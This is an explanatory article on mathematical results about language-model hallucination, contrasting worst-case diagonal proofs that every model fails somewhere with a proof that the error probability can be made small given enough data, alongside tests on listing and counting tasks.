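# Worst-case proofs that language models hallucinate, and how often they do so on realistic queries

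## Two questions about error: whether it can happen and how often it does

A language model is a program that takes text as input and returns text, such as an answer to a question or a translation. Sometimes its output is fluent but false, which researchers call a hallucination. Most work on hallucination consists of experiments in which researchers run a model on a set of questions and count the wrong answers. A smaller body of work consists of theorems, two of which seem at first to contradict each other.

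Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that for every language model a computer can run, there is some task on which it gives wrong answers to infinitely many inputs, regardless of its design or training data. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, proved that a suitable training method can bring the probability of a wrong answer below any chosen positive level, given enough correct examples, though the number needed may be enormous. The press read the first result as a forecast about products, as in the title of Scientific American's April 2024 article, *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*.

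Both theorems are correct. They concern different properties of the same set of mistakes, and seeing this takes a few definitions.

### Inputs, models and acceptable answers

The possible inputs are all the finite strings over a finite alphabet of letters, digits and punctuation marks. There are infinitely many of them, but they can be listed, shortest first. A model, written h, is a computable function from strings to strings, meaning a program that stops after finitely many steps on any input and returns a string. This definition does not mention neural networks, training data or prompts, so it includes lookup tables as well as any chatbot that always gives the same reply to the same message.

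Xu and colleagues define correctness with a function f that assigns each input its one correct output. Suzuki and colleagues allow a set of acceptable answers for each input, which is closer to ordinary practice, since "Paris" and "It's Paris" both answer a question about the capital of France. They require only that the set is never empty. Even a question with no yes-or-no answer meets this condition. For example, the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets, so an acceptable reply to "Is it true?" is that those axioms leave it open. Together, the acceptable answers to all inputs make up the ground truth, or "world" for short.

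A model hallucinates on an input when its output is not among the acceptable answers. The model's failure set is the set of inputs on which it hallucinates.

So far nothing in the picture reflects how often anybody types a given input. Suzuki and colleagues therefore add a query distribution, μ, which gives every string a probability of being the next query. If S is a query drawn from μ, the hallucination probability of the model is

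HP(h) = Pr(h(S) is not acceptable).

It is the sum of the probabilities μ assigns to the members of the failure set. Statisticians have long called this quantity 0-1 risk. It extends easily to a chatbot that picks its words partly at random. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) multiply the probability of each prompt by the probability that the model gives a particular wrong response to it, then sum over all prompts and all wrong responses.

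The hallucination probability depends on a model, a ground truth and a query distribution. The inevitability theorem involves a model and a ground truth but no query distribution, so it cannot give a probability of error.

### Four properties of a failure set

One can ask whether a failure set has any members, how many it has, what share of some list of inputs belongs to it, and how probable it is under μ. These are different questions, as a very small example shows, though people move between them as if they were degrees of one thing.

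Suppose the chatbot on a museum's website only ever receives five queries, with the probabilities below, and three models compete for the job.

| Query | Probability | Model A | Model B | Model C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| When do you open? | 0.6 | right | wrong | right |
| What does a ticket cost? | 0.25 | right | right | wrong |
| Is there parking? | 0.1 | right | right | wrong |
| Is there a cloakroom? | 0.049 | right | right | wrong |
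| When did you replace the roof? | 0.001 | wrong | right | wrong |
| **Queries failed** | | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Hallucination probability** | | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

All three models answer some questions wrongly. A and B each fail on one question in five, so both score 80% on a test that asks every question once. Yet over 10,000 queries from visitors, A will give about 10 wrong answers and B about 6,000. C fails on four times as many questions as B but gives wrong answers to fewer visitors.

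The last row also changes if visitors ask different questions, even when the models stay the same. Suppose the roof starts to leak, the local paper reports it, and the question about the roof swaps probabilities with the one about opening hours. A's hallucination probability would then be 0.6, and B's would be 0.001.

The four properties differ more when there are infinitely many inputs. "The share of all strings" has no meaning without an order or a weighting, so shares always refer to a particular finite list, such as a benchmark. An infinite count of failures carries little information about their frequency. A model could answer correctly on every input of up to a billion characters and wrongly on everything longer. Its failure set would be infinite, but nobody typing at a keyboard would ever reach it. Conversely, the hallucination probability can be exactly zero even when the failure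 set is large, provided μ gives no probability to anything in it.

Xu and colleagues anticipate the objection that failure on a single input might be negligible, and they reply with a second theorem, which shows that there are infinitely many failures. But the number of failures does not settle whether they are important. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) give a version of the same theorem and conclude that hallucination is "pervasive rather than exceptional". This does not follow, because "pervasive" describes a share or probability, and the proof contains no distribution from which to derive either.

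Xu and colleagues are more careful elsewhere. In an appendix, they distinguish their claim from the usual one in learning theory, which concerns reaching an error rate below some ε. They argue that theirs is the relevant claim because they are asking whether hallucination can be eliminated completely. They list as one limitation that their work offers little insight from a probabilistic perspective, and they include how to quantify the risk of hallucination on real tasks among the open problems.

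### Whether the model or the world comes first

The other source of confusion is the order of "for every" and "there is". Logicians call these phrases quantifiers, and swapping them can turn a true statement into a false one. (Every person has a mother. It is not the case that some one woman is the mother of everybody.)

An exam of five yes-or-no questions has 32 possible answer sheets and 32 possible answer keys. If a model hands in its sheet before the examiner writes the key, the examiner can reverse every answer, so for every sheet there is a key that gives it zero marks. There is also a perfect sheet for every key, because once the key is fixed, one of the 32 sheets matches it on all five questions. Both statements are true of the same exam, and we can't tell from either which key is in use.

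The most general theorem of Xu and colleagues has the first form, because they prove that for every model there is a world in which it fails. As they note in a footnote, that world changes with the model. The world is also computable, meaning that some program can compute the right answers in it. That program is itself a model under the definition above, and it makes no mistakes in that world. So the theorem does not describe a single task on which every model fails.

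Stronger versions give a single ground truth that contradicts every model in a collection. On the five-question exam, no key can contradict all 32 sheets, since one sheet always matches it, but this limit doesn't apply when there are infinitely many inputs. Xu and colleagues use a diagonal argument, which goes down a list of models and builds a ground truth that contradicts each of them somewhere. This gives a single computable ground truth for any collection of models that a program can list. Suzuki and colleagues get a single ground truth on which every computable model fails infinitely often. That ground truth cannot be computable, because a program that computed it would be a model without failures. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* summarizes such results by saying that for any given model one can construct a "nemesis" query that it cannot answer correctly.

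*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) should specify that the model's answer to the query is wrong only relative to a ground truth constructed to make it wrong.

In the positive theorem, the ground truth is fixed before the model is trained, so the training examples can carry information about it into the model. Suzuki and colleagues give one training method and show that, for every ground truth and every μ, training on enough correct examples from that ground truth will very probably produce a model whose hallucination probability is below the chosen target. The target can be one in a thousand or one in a billion, but never zero, so the theorem holds even for a ground truth on which every model fails on infinitely many inputs.

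Much of the public argument treats a result about some formal world as a result about the real one. Xu and colleagues proved that for any model there is a ground truth it cannot learn, but they told Scientific American that there is a part of the real world it cannot learn. The proof does not show that users ever ask about anything that follows that ground truth, and Xu and colleagues support this further claim only by treating their formal world as a part of the real one. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, told the magazine that the proof appeared accurate but was too broad to give much insight into why particular errors happen. He added that models also hallucinate on simple requests, which a theorem about unlearnable tasks does not explain.

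### What counts as a wrong answer

The formal definition of hallucination is much broader than the everyday meaning. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses the term for cases where a model confidently gives an answer that is not true. In the theorems, any unacceptable output counts, including a wrong sum or an incomplete list. Xu and colleagues asked five models to list all 128 seven-letter strings that use only "a" and "b". All five failed, so all five hallucinated under the definition, though few people would call an incomplete list a hallucination. Where the ground truth allows only one correct output, even an accurate paraphrase counts as a failure.

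*Innovation* (2026) uses another definition, from a framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala. A fact is any statement that the source of the training documents can produce, and a model hallucinates if it gives any positive probability to anything else. If the source is Wikipedia, a true sentence that is absent from Wikipedia is a hallucination. The definition also doesn't distinguish a model that would produce one such sentence in a trillion attempts from a model that produces little else.

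The most consequential choice is how to treat "I don't know". If that reply is acceptable for every input, a model that always gives it never fails, so hallucination is not inevitable. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this and restrict their claim to models that eventually answer some question outside their training data. Kalai and colleagues describe a less trivial program that also avoids hallucination. It uses a database to answer a fixed set of questions and a calculator to do arithmetic, and says "I don't know" to everything else. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, which have completed just the first stage of training, where they learn to imitate a large body of text.

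Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, states exactly what systems give up by abstaining on yes-or-no questions. He lets a system reply "yes", "no" or "abstain" and counts only wrong definite answers as hallucinations. A system can then avoid all error by always abstaining, so its coverage, the set of questions to which it gives a definite answer, also matters. For any consistent formal theory strong enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem to apply, no program can answer "yes" to every sentence the theory proves and "no" to every sentence it refutes, even if it may abstain on all the others. Imamura notes that this is a worst-case result and does not estimate how often deployed models hallucinate.

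Whether abstentions count as failures affects measured failure rates as much as it affects theorems. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions with one right answer each, its model gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of the questions correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. If only wrong answers count as failures, the newer model fails on 26% of the questions and the older one on 75%. If abstentions count too, the rates are 78% and 76%, so the older model does slightly better.

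## What worst-case proofs show about where models fail

The proof that every model fails somewhere adapts Georg Cantor's nineteenth-century method for showing that some infinite sets are larger than others. Xu and colleagues imagine a table with a row for every model and a column for every input. Here is its top left corner, with single letters as outputs for readability. The last two rows are possible ground truths.

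| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model 1 | **a** | c | b | a |
| Model 2 | b | **b** | b | d |
| Model 3 | a | a | **d** | a |
| Model 4 | c | a | a | **a** |
| Diagonal ground truth | b | c | e | b |
| Cumulative ground truth | b | a | a | b |

In the diagonal ground truth, the correct answer for each column is the letter after the one in bold. Model 1 answers "a" to input 1, so the correct answer there is "b". Every model is therefore wrong on the input that shares its number, however large the table. It may still be right on other inputs, as Model 1 is on input 2.

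This guarantees only one failure per model. The second theorem of Xu and colleagues, which guarantees infinitely many, uses the cumulative ground truth, in which the correct answer to input i is the first letter that none of the first i models gives. On input 3, Models 1 to 3 answer "b", "b" and "d", so the correct answer is "a". In symbols,

f(sᵢ) ∉ {h₁(sᵢ), h₂(sᵢ), …, hᵢ(sᵢ)}.

Some answer is always left over, because finitely many models can use up only finitely many strings.

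The ground truth differs from the k-th model's output on input k and every later input, so that model can be right on at most k − 1 inputs. Model 3, for example, is right on input 2 but wrong from input 3 onward.

More training doesn't help, because Xu and colleagues give each model one row for its untrained state, another for its state after one example, and so on. They merge all the models' rows into a single list, so an extra example only moves a model to a different row. The construction isn't circular, even though the examples come from the ground truth it is still building, because the state in row k has seen at most k − 1 examples, and the construction fixes the answers to those before it reaches column k.

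If a program can list the models, the cumulative ground truth that defeats them all is computable. On input i, a program can run the first i models and pick the first string that none of them returned. All existing language models run in time at most polynomial in the length of the input, and a program can list all functions that do, so one computable ground truth defeats every existing model. But no program can list every computable model, because the diagonal ground truth for such a list would itself be a computable model missing from it.

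For computable models in general, Xu and colleagues therefore prove a third theorem, which applies to one model at a time. The rows are now that model's successive training states. In that world, the state that has seen n examples fails on input n + 1 and every later input, so learning from examples never helps the model with a new input.

Suzuki and colleagues strengthen this in their Theorem 8. They observe that a complete list of the computable models exists, even though no program can print it. The list exists because every model is a program, and programs are finite strings, which can be put in order. Applying the cumulative construction to this list gives one ground truth on which the k-th computable model fails from input k onward, for every k. However, no program can compute this ground truth, as explained in the previous section.

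### Where the guaranteed failures begin

In these proofs, where a model's guaranteed failures begin depends on its row number, which depends on the order in which the models are listed. If the list runs from the shortest program to the longest, a program of n bits is near row 2ⁿ, because there are about 2ⁿ programs of that length. Its guaranteed failures therefore begin near input number 2ⁿ. The inputs also run from shortest to longest, so that input is about n bits long, or about as long as the model's own file.

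One of the models that Xu and colleagues tested, a version of Llama 3, has 70 billion four-bit parameters, which take up about 35 gigabytes. It can read about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, or some 30 kilobytes of English. With this ordering, the construction does not guarantee even one failure on inputs the model can read. Moving the same model to row 1 produces a different ground truth, under which the model fails on every input. Neither ground truth has any known connection with what people ask the model.

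Under the cumulative ground truth, each model is right on only finitely many inputs, so the share of failures among the first N inputs approaches 100% as N grows, however good the model is. That share doesn't predict how often users will see errors, because the proofs don't specify a distribution of queries.

*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* extends the diagonal argument to models that assign probabilities to several outputs. It defines the ground truth so that each model's most probable output is wrong on one input. The model's chance of error on that input is therefore at least the probability of that output, which is at least one divided by the number of possible outputs. If outputs can be up to 1,000 characters long and use 100 different symbols, the guaranteed chance of error is only about 1 in 10²⁰⁰⁰. The paper describes its results as worst-case and independent of any distribution.

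Xu and colleagues also construct a failure on a more ordinary question, which of two items ranks higher. They train a model on every comparison among the first 2n items, ask it to rank the next two, and then define the correct order as the reverse of its answer. They can always do this because both new items rank above all the old ones, so the earlier comparisons don't show which of the two is higher. A person with the same examples could only guess too. The model fails here because it lacks information that a better architecture would not supply.

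### Learning without any error and learning with a little

Most learning theory doesn't require a perfect model. In probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a learner succeeds if, with probability at least 1 − δ, it finds a model whose error rate is at most ε. Xu and colleagues discuss PAC learning in their Appendix G because the set of all computable functions is already known not to be PAC learnable. They explain that this means no algorithm that runs in time polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ can meet this criterion in every formal world and for every distribution of inputs.

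Their own theorem has no time limit and no tolerance for error, so they hold that the PAC result does not answer their question. Even when learning fails within polynomial time, a slower method might still remove every error.

An example in the same appendix shows that Xu and colleagues' definition of hallucination does not measure how many mistakes a model makes. The example uses the class of all functions that return 0 on all but finitely many inputs. A learner that memorizes the exceptions it has seen and answers 0 to everything else will make a mistake at each new exception, so no fixed limit on mistakes holds for the whole class. After the last exception the learner is right about everything, so Xu and colleagues count it as free of hallucination. By the same definition, a model does hallucinate if it never corrects its answer to a single string, even one that nobody will ever type.

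They also prove, in Theorem E3, that for any class of computable ground truths that a program can list, some model can learn every member without error from finitely many examples. The standard method is to go down the list and adopt the first ground truth that agrees with all the examples so far. Each false candidate listed before the true one disagrees with it on some input, so a finite set of examples that includes those inputs eliminates them all. This doesn't conflict with the diagonal argument. A ground truth that every model on a list gets wrong can't itself be on that list, since one of the models would then match it exactly.

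So whether perfect learning is possible depends on which ground truths one allows, and the theorems do not show which of these resemble real tasks. In Appendix H, Xu and colleagues leave open which real tasks models can provably handle without hallucination, and suggest that probabilistic methods could help bound the risk on the others. They also state that their theorems do not explain hallucinations on problems that a model has the computational capacity to solve.

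### Tests on tasks chosen for their difficulty

Between December 2023 and May 2024, Xu and colleagues tested five models on a task that is prone to hallucination according to their theory. The models had to list every string of length m over the letters "a" and "b", and then over "a", "b" and "c". Each model had three runs per task and passed if any run contained all the right strings and no others, with duplicates allowed. All five failed the longest two-letter case, which used strings of seven letters. A few lines of code would have solved the task, but the prompt told the models to answer directly, not with a script.

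| Model | Longest length passed, two letters (tested up to 7) | Longest length passed, three letters (tested up to 5) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5 | 3 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 6 | 5 |

In theory, models should fail at some string length because the number of strings doubles with each extra letter, while the models run in polynomial time. The argument doesn't establish which length. At length 7, the complete answer is only 896 characters long, and Xu and colleagues were surprised that models failed on something so far below their capacity.

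Two results suggest that the amount of computation required did not cause the failure. GPT-4 Turbo listed all 243 five-letter strings over "a", "b" and "c", a longer answer than the 128 strings it failed to list. But it failed the same task with "x", "y" and "z", which requires just as much computation.

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, make a related argument about the same task. They reason that the number of operations a model performs on a prompt of N tokens is roughly proportional to N², so it cannot carry out a task that needs exponentially many. But a model repeats its computation for every token it produces, so a longer list receives more computation. They reply that producing likely tokens one after another is not the same as carrying out the task, but they don't test any model on it. The argument can explain little at short lengths. They measured a small version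 of Llama 3.2 performing about 109 billion operations on a prompt of 17 tokens, far more than a program needs to write out 128 strings.

A simpler explanation is that small errors add up. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that failures on counting, logic and travel planning become more common as the problems grow, and notes that even a small chance of error at each step makes overall failure likely over many steps. Suppose a model gets each of the 896 characters right with probability 99.9%, independently of the others. It will produce a perfect list about 41% of the time. Counting only the best of three attempts raises its pass rate to about 79%.

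Newer models have the same trouble with tasks that no complexity bound puts out of reach. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (2026) tested models on repeating strings made up of only two different letters. Copying takes time proportional to the length of the string, but every model became less accurate as the strings grew from about 130 letters to about 4,000. The models did especially badly on strings with many repeated parts. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested exact counting and found that accuracy stays near 100% up to a critical length, which varies by model, and then drops sharply. Accuracy typically falls from above 80% to below 20% over a stretch only a tenth as long as the critical length.

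Xu and colleagues found something similar in 2024 when they asked five models to return the n-th character of a string, a task they cite as one that some model can learn without error. All five could return the first character, but none could reliably return the fifth once the strings were 256 characters long. Xu and colleagues took this as a sign that the models had not reached their theoretical limits.

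Some of these failures depend on how people use the model. *Toward Faithful and Complete Answer Construction from a Single Document* (2026) argues that a model listing items in one pass will omit some even with unlimited room, because it has no criterion for when the list is complete. The paper proposes having an explicit algorithm run the enumeration and call the model repeatedly for the small steps.

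These tests don't measure how often models err in everyday use, because the testers chose the tasks and their sizes to find a breaking point. In the listing experiment, GPT-4 Turbo passed 11 of 12 tasks and Llama 2 passed 3 of 12. GPT-4 Turbo would have had a perfect score if the tests had stopped at length 2, and would probably have failed most of them if they had continued to length 50. Estimating an error rate for users would require knowing how often they ask for complete lists of strings, and of what length. The other tasks that Xu and colleagues name as prone to hallucination, such as deciding whether any choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula, come from complexity theory. They raise the same problem, because the hardness results concern the hardest formulas, and many others are easy.

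### A worst-case game that does have an error rate

Worst-case reasoning can produce an error rate if there is something to count, as there is in language generation in the limit, a setting that Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan introduced in 2024. Here a language is any infinite set of strings, which one can think of as all the valid statements of some kind.

*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (2025) describes a game in which an adversary secretly picks a language from a collection that the algorithm knows. The adversary then reveals the language's strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string eventually appears. In an older version of the game, due to Mark Gold and Dana Angluin, the algorithm had to identify the language, which is impossible for most interesting collections. In the new version, it only has to output a valid string that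 the adversary has not yet revealed. The algorithm never learns whether its outputs were valid, and it wins if it eventually stops making errors.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that an algorithm can win whenever the collection is countable, meaning that one can number its languages 1, 2, 3 and so on. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, turn to uncountable collections and let the algorithm go on making errors forever. If Wₜ is the number of errors in the first t outputs, the algorithm's hallucination rate is at most β when

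lim sup Wₜ / t ≤ β as t → ∞.

The share of errors may rise above β early on, but in the long run it cannot keep exceeding β by any fixed margin. The bound must hold for every language in the collection and every order in which the adversary might reveal it. A rate of 0 still allows infinitely many errors. For example, an algorithm that errs only at steps 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on makes just 19 errors in the first million steps.

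Some collections require this allowance. In one of them, the strings come in groups of growing size, and a language that contains one string of a group contains the whole group. After seeing one string, the algorithm can safely answer with others from the same group until the adversary has revealed them all. It then has to guess a string from the next group, and the adversary makes the guess wrong by picking a different group. The algorithm makes infinitely many of these errors, but they become increasingly rare. After 5,050 steps the adversary has used up at most 100 groups, so the algorithm has made at most 100 errors, or about 2%. After 500,500 steps the limit is 1,000 errors, or about 0.2%.

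For every β above 0 and up to 1, Panigrahi and colleagues build a collection for which some algorithm achieves the rate β and no algorithm achieves a lower one. For example, suppose β is 25% and the game is divided into stages of 100 steps. In each stage, the language contains 76 strings that the algorithm can infer once it has seen one of them, and 24 that the adversary picks from a pool of 200 as it goes. The adversary reveals the 76 first. For 75 steps the algorithm can respond with one that has not been revealed, but for the other 25 it has to guess. The adversary never picks a string from the pool that the algorithm has already guessed. It also has 101 options for the next stage, so it can always choose one that the algorithm has not guessed. At least 25 of every 100 outputs are therefore wrong, whatever the algorithm does.

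The extreme case is the collection of all infinite sets of positive whole numbers. The adversary reveals 1, the algorithm answers, say, 7, and the adversary reveals 8. If the adversary always reveals a number larger than any revealed or guessed so far, it skips all the algorithm's guesses, and the algorithm never produces a valid output. As in the diagonal argument, the adversary decides what is correct after seeing the output.

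Such collections are very different from the languages that people write down. There are only countably many programs, so the languages that a program or grammar can describe form a countable collection. For that collection, finitely many errors are enough, so the rate is 0.

An algorithm can keep its error rate low by producing only a tiny part of the language, so researchers also measure breadth, the share of the language's strings that the algorithm ever produces, counted along a fixed ordering. For countable collections, the best share that an algorithm can guarantee is one half, because the adversary can reveal the other strings first. Panigrahi and colleagues show that tolerating errors does not always increase the breadth an algorithm can guarantee. Their example is the collection of all sets of whole numbers that contain every power of 2. An algorithm that outputs only powers of 2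 is never wrong, but these make up a vanishing share of the numbers. The adversary can prevent any algorithm from covering more than a vanishing share of the language, no matter how many errors the algorithm may make. More generally, for every breadth up to one half and every error rate β above 0, they construct a collection on which an algorithm can achieve both but cannot improve on either, even if it gives up the other entirely.

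They leave open whether a higher error rate does increase breadth on some collections. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, find that allowing more errors increases breadth in a variant where the adversary may withhold part of the language forever. If the adversary reveals almost nothing, an algorithm that may err forever, at a rate that shrinks to 0, can still cover nearly the whole language, while one that must eventually stop making errors can guarantee almost no coverage.

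The rate β in these theorems is the share of the algorithm's own outputs that are errors, counted in the order it produces them. The game has no users or queries, so it has no query distribution. The algorithm chooses its outputs and may repeat them. If it gives the same valid string 90 times and ten different invalid strings once each, its error rate over those steps is 10%, although ten of its eleven distinct strings are wrong. The hierarchy of rates still holds when Panigrahi and colleagues forbid repetition. The rate is also a limit, so it puts no bound on errors in the first billion outputs. It can't be converted into a probability by drawing a string at random from all strings, because, as Strauss and colleagues note, an infinite set of strings has no uniform distribution.

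## A proof that the error probability can be made as small as one likes

An infinite set of strings has no uniform distribution, but it has many others. For example, one distribution gives the first string on a list a probability of 1/2, the next 1/4, the next 1/8 and so on. Any distribution over strings puts nearly all of its probability on finitely many of them, so a model that answers those correctly will rarely be wrong. Suzuki and colleagues use this observation to prove a guarantee, their Theorem 21.

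Suzuki and colleagues set out to answer Xu and colleagues under the rules of the inevitability theorem. A rebuttal may pick a convenient training method and data, but an opponent picks the ground truth. Suzuki and colleagues let the opponent pick the query distribution μ as well. They assume nothing about grammar or meaning, and they don't assume that the ground truth is computable.

They could have made error-free learning possible by allowing only ground truths from some countable collection. They reject this as a reply to Xu and colleagues because the diagonal argument depends on having uncountably many possible ground truths, and nobody can guarantee that the real one belongs to the chosen collection.

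### What the theorem assumes

Here, a trainer is any procedure that takes a finite list of question-answer pairs and returns a model. One example is pretraining a neural network on general text and then fine-tuning it on the pairs.

The training questions must be independent draws from μ, the same distribution that later queries come from. If a tenth of later queries are about parking, about a tenth of the training questions will be too. *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) calls this the "closed environment assumption".

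Every training answer must also be acceptable, though two examples may give different acceptable answers to the same question. Suzuki and colleagues concede that this is a strong condition, but say the argument would essentially still work as long as the most common answer to each question were acceptable. Somebody also has to supply the answers, and no program could do so for the non-computable ground truth of their Theorem 8.

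The guarantee has the same form as PAC learning, with a tolerance ε for error and a tolerance δ for bad luck in the training data. Hallucinations are negligible at these tolerances, for a given μ and a given number of examples m̄, if for every ground truth and every m ≥ m̄ the model h trained on m examples satisfies

Pr(HP(h) < ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

HP(h) is a probability over the next query, while the outer probability is over the training set. If both tolerances are 0.1, at least 90% of training sets must produce a model that gives a wrong answer to fewer than one query in ten.

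Suzuki and colleagues prove in Theorem 21 that a single trainer achieves this for every μ and every pair of positive tolerances, given enough examples. The number of examples needed may depend on μ, so they call hallucinations "non-uniformly" negligible over the set of all distributions.

Choosing the amount of data in advance, without knowing μ, also requires a bound on how long queries tend to be. For each length n, the bound gives a minimum share of queries that have at most n characters, and these shares must approach 100% as n grows. One amount of data is then enough for every distribution that satisfies the bound, and hallucinations are "uniformly" negligible over those distributions.

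### A model that only memorizes

The proof uses a very simple trainer, which Suzuki and colleagues call the Rote Memorizer. It stores every training pair in a table. The resulting model returns the stored answer if a query is in the table and the empty string otherwise.

Since the training answers are acceptable, the memorizer is never wrong about a query in its table. The proof counts every other query as a failure, even when an empty reply would be acceptable under the ground truth. The hallucination probability is therefore at most the probability that the next query is missing from the table.

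The proof holds whether or not a program can compute the ground truth, because the memorizer only stores finitely many of the ground truth's values, and a program can always look up an entry in a finite table.

The museum chatbot from the first section shows how quickly the hallucination probability can become small. A query with probability p is missing from all m training examples with probability (1 − p)ᵐ, in which case it adds p to the hallucination probability. The expected hallucination probability is therefore at most the sum of p(1 − p)ᵐ over all queries. For the museum's five queries and 100 examples, this sum is about 0.0012. The question about the roof contributes about three quarters of it. The memorizer has a 90% chance of never having seen that question, but only one visitor in a thousand asks it.

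The general proof must hold for every μ, including those that spread their probability over a very large number of strings. It divides queries into long ones, rare short ones and common short ones.

For any length n, let t be an upper bound on the probability that a query has more than n characters. The memorizer might fail on all of these long queries, which adds at most t to its hallucination probability.

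Only finitely many strings, say k, have n characters or fewer. We can rank them by probability and, starting from the least likely, set strings aside for as long as their total probability stays below t. Even if the memorizer fails on all of these rare strings too, that adds less than another t to its error probability.

The remaining strings are the common ones, and each has a probability of at least t/k. Adding the least likely common string to the rare ones would bring their total probability to t or more. The enlarged group has at most k members, so their average probability is at least t/k. No member is more likely than the added string, so that string's probability is at least the average.

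The training data probably contains every common string. The chance that m independent draws all miss a particular one is at most

(1 − t/k)ᵐ ≤ e^(−mt/k).

There are at most k common strings, so the chance that the data lacks at least one of them is at most k·e^(−mt/k). This bound shrinks towards zero as m grows. If the data contains them all, the hallucination probability is below t + t = 2t.

To find a sufficient m, Suzuki and colleagues replace k with a slightly larger and simpler number, A = |Σ|^(n+1), where |Σ| is the number of characters in the alphabet. They then choose m so that the chance of missing a common string is at most 2t as well. This gives

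m = (A/t) · ln(A/(2t)).

(Their Proposition 26 prints Σ*, the infinite set of all strings, instead of the alphabet Σ by mistake, but the proof in their Appendix C ends with the right symbol.) Given targets ε and δ, one picks n large enough that t is less than half the smaller target.

This proves the uniform guarantee. The non-uniform guarantee follows because the length distribution of queries drawn from any particular μ can serve as the bound. For any t, there is a length n that queries exceed with probability below t.

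### How many examples are enough

With t = 0.04, the hallucination probability and the chance of an unlucky training set are both at most 0.08, which is below 0.1. Here is the calculation for a tiny alphabet and for an alphabet of 26 letters plus a space.

| | Two letters | 27 characters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length that at most 4% of queries exceed (n) | 10 | 20 |
| Strings up to that length (k) | 2,047 | 4.4 × 10²⁸ |
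| A = \|Σ\|^(n+1) | 2,048 | 1.1 × 10³⁰ |
| Sufficient number of examples (m) | about 520,000 | about 2 × 10³³ |

In the two-letter case, each common string has a probability of at least about 1 in 51,000. In 520,000 examples, even the least likely common string should appear about ten times, and the chance that it never appears is roughly 1 in 25,000. Over about 2,000 strings, the chance that the data misses any of them is therefore at most 8%.

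The number for 27 characters is far larger than any real dataset. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, says the larger model was pretrained on 33 trillion tokens. Even if each token were a complete question with its answer, the formula would require about 6 × 10¹⁹ corpora of that size. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimates that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, holds hundreds of trillions of words before filtering, which is still too few by a factor of more than 10¹⁸.

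Twenty characters is also short for a prompt. "When do you open" fits, but "what does a ticket cost" has 23. Each additional character multiplies the required number of examples by about 28. If 4% of prompts might exceed 1,000 characters, which is closer to how people use chatbots, the required number has more than 1,400 digits.

For the same reason, greater accuracy requires far more examples. Halving t only doubles the factor 1/t, but n has to rise too, because fewer queries are allowed to exceed it. If n rises from 20 to 30, the required number of examples grows by a factor of about 600 trillion.

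These numbers of examples are enough even for the least favorable distribution, and a particular distribution may need far fewer. For the museum's chatbot, whose questions are up to 29 characters long without punctuation, the formula gives more than 10³⁷ examples to get the error probability below 0.1. But 22 are enough, because that many will include the three most common questions with a probability of about 90%. The formula gives such a large number because it uses only the lengths of the queries, so it has to cover the case where visitors ask an astronomical number of different questions with nearly equal probability.

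### Why a better algorithm doesn't help in the worst case

Suzuki and colleagues show that, in the worst case, even a cleverer trainer can't manage with much less data than the memorizer, which does not generalize. They use a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, a standard result that no learning method succeeds on every task. In *Understanding Machine Learning* (2014), Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David prove the theorem for questions with two possible answers.

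Suppose a trainer will receive m examples. An opponent takes a pool of 2m queries, makes them all equally likely, and decides the correct answer to each by tossing a coin. The m examples cover at most half of the pool. The answers to the other queries are independent of the examples, so any model the trainer produces will get half of them wrong on average. The average error over the whole pool is therefore at least 1/4.

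That average is over all the answer keys the coin could have produced. Some key must be at least as bad for the trainer as the average, so the opponent can choose that key instead of flipping the coin. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David compute the average by pairing keys that differ on a single unseen query. Both keys in a pair give the same training data, so the trainer returns the same model, and that model is right on the query under exactly one of the two keys.

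If each query has p possible answers, a model guesses wrong on an unseen query with probability (p − 1)/p, and the bound becomes (p − 1)/(2p). A language model can answer with any string, so the opponent can make p arbitrarily large. Suzuki and colleagues conclude in Theorem 27 that, for any trainer and any fixed amount of data, some ground truth and query distribution make the expected hallucination probability at least 1/2.

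An average of 1/2 could in principle hide a few terrible training sets among many good ones, but only up to a point. A hallucination probability can't exceed 1. If it reached 1/4 on fewer than a third of training sets, the average would be less than

1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/2.

So under the same ground truth and distribution, the model has a hallucination probability of at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/3.

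The opponent can raise the expected error further with a bigger pool. If there are 100m equally likely queries, the examples cover at most 1% of them, and the expected error can be close to 99%.

This worst case differs from the one in the diagonal argument. The ground truth is computable, since it amounts to a finite list of arbitrary answers, and another model could get them all right. The bound also applies to trainers that no computer could run. As in the ranking task of Xu and colleagues, the model fails because it lacks information.

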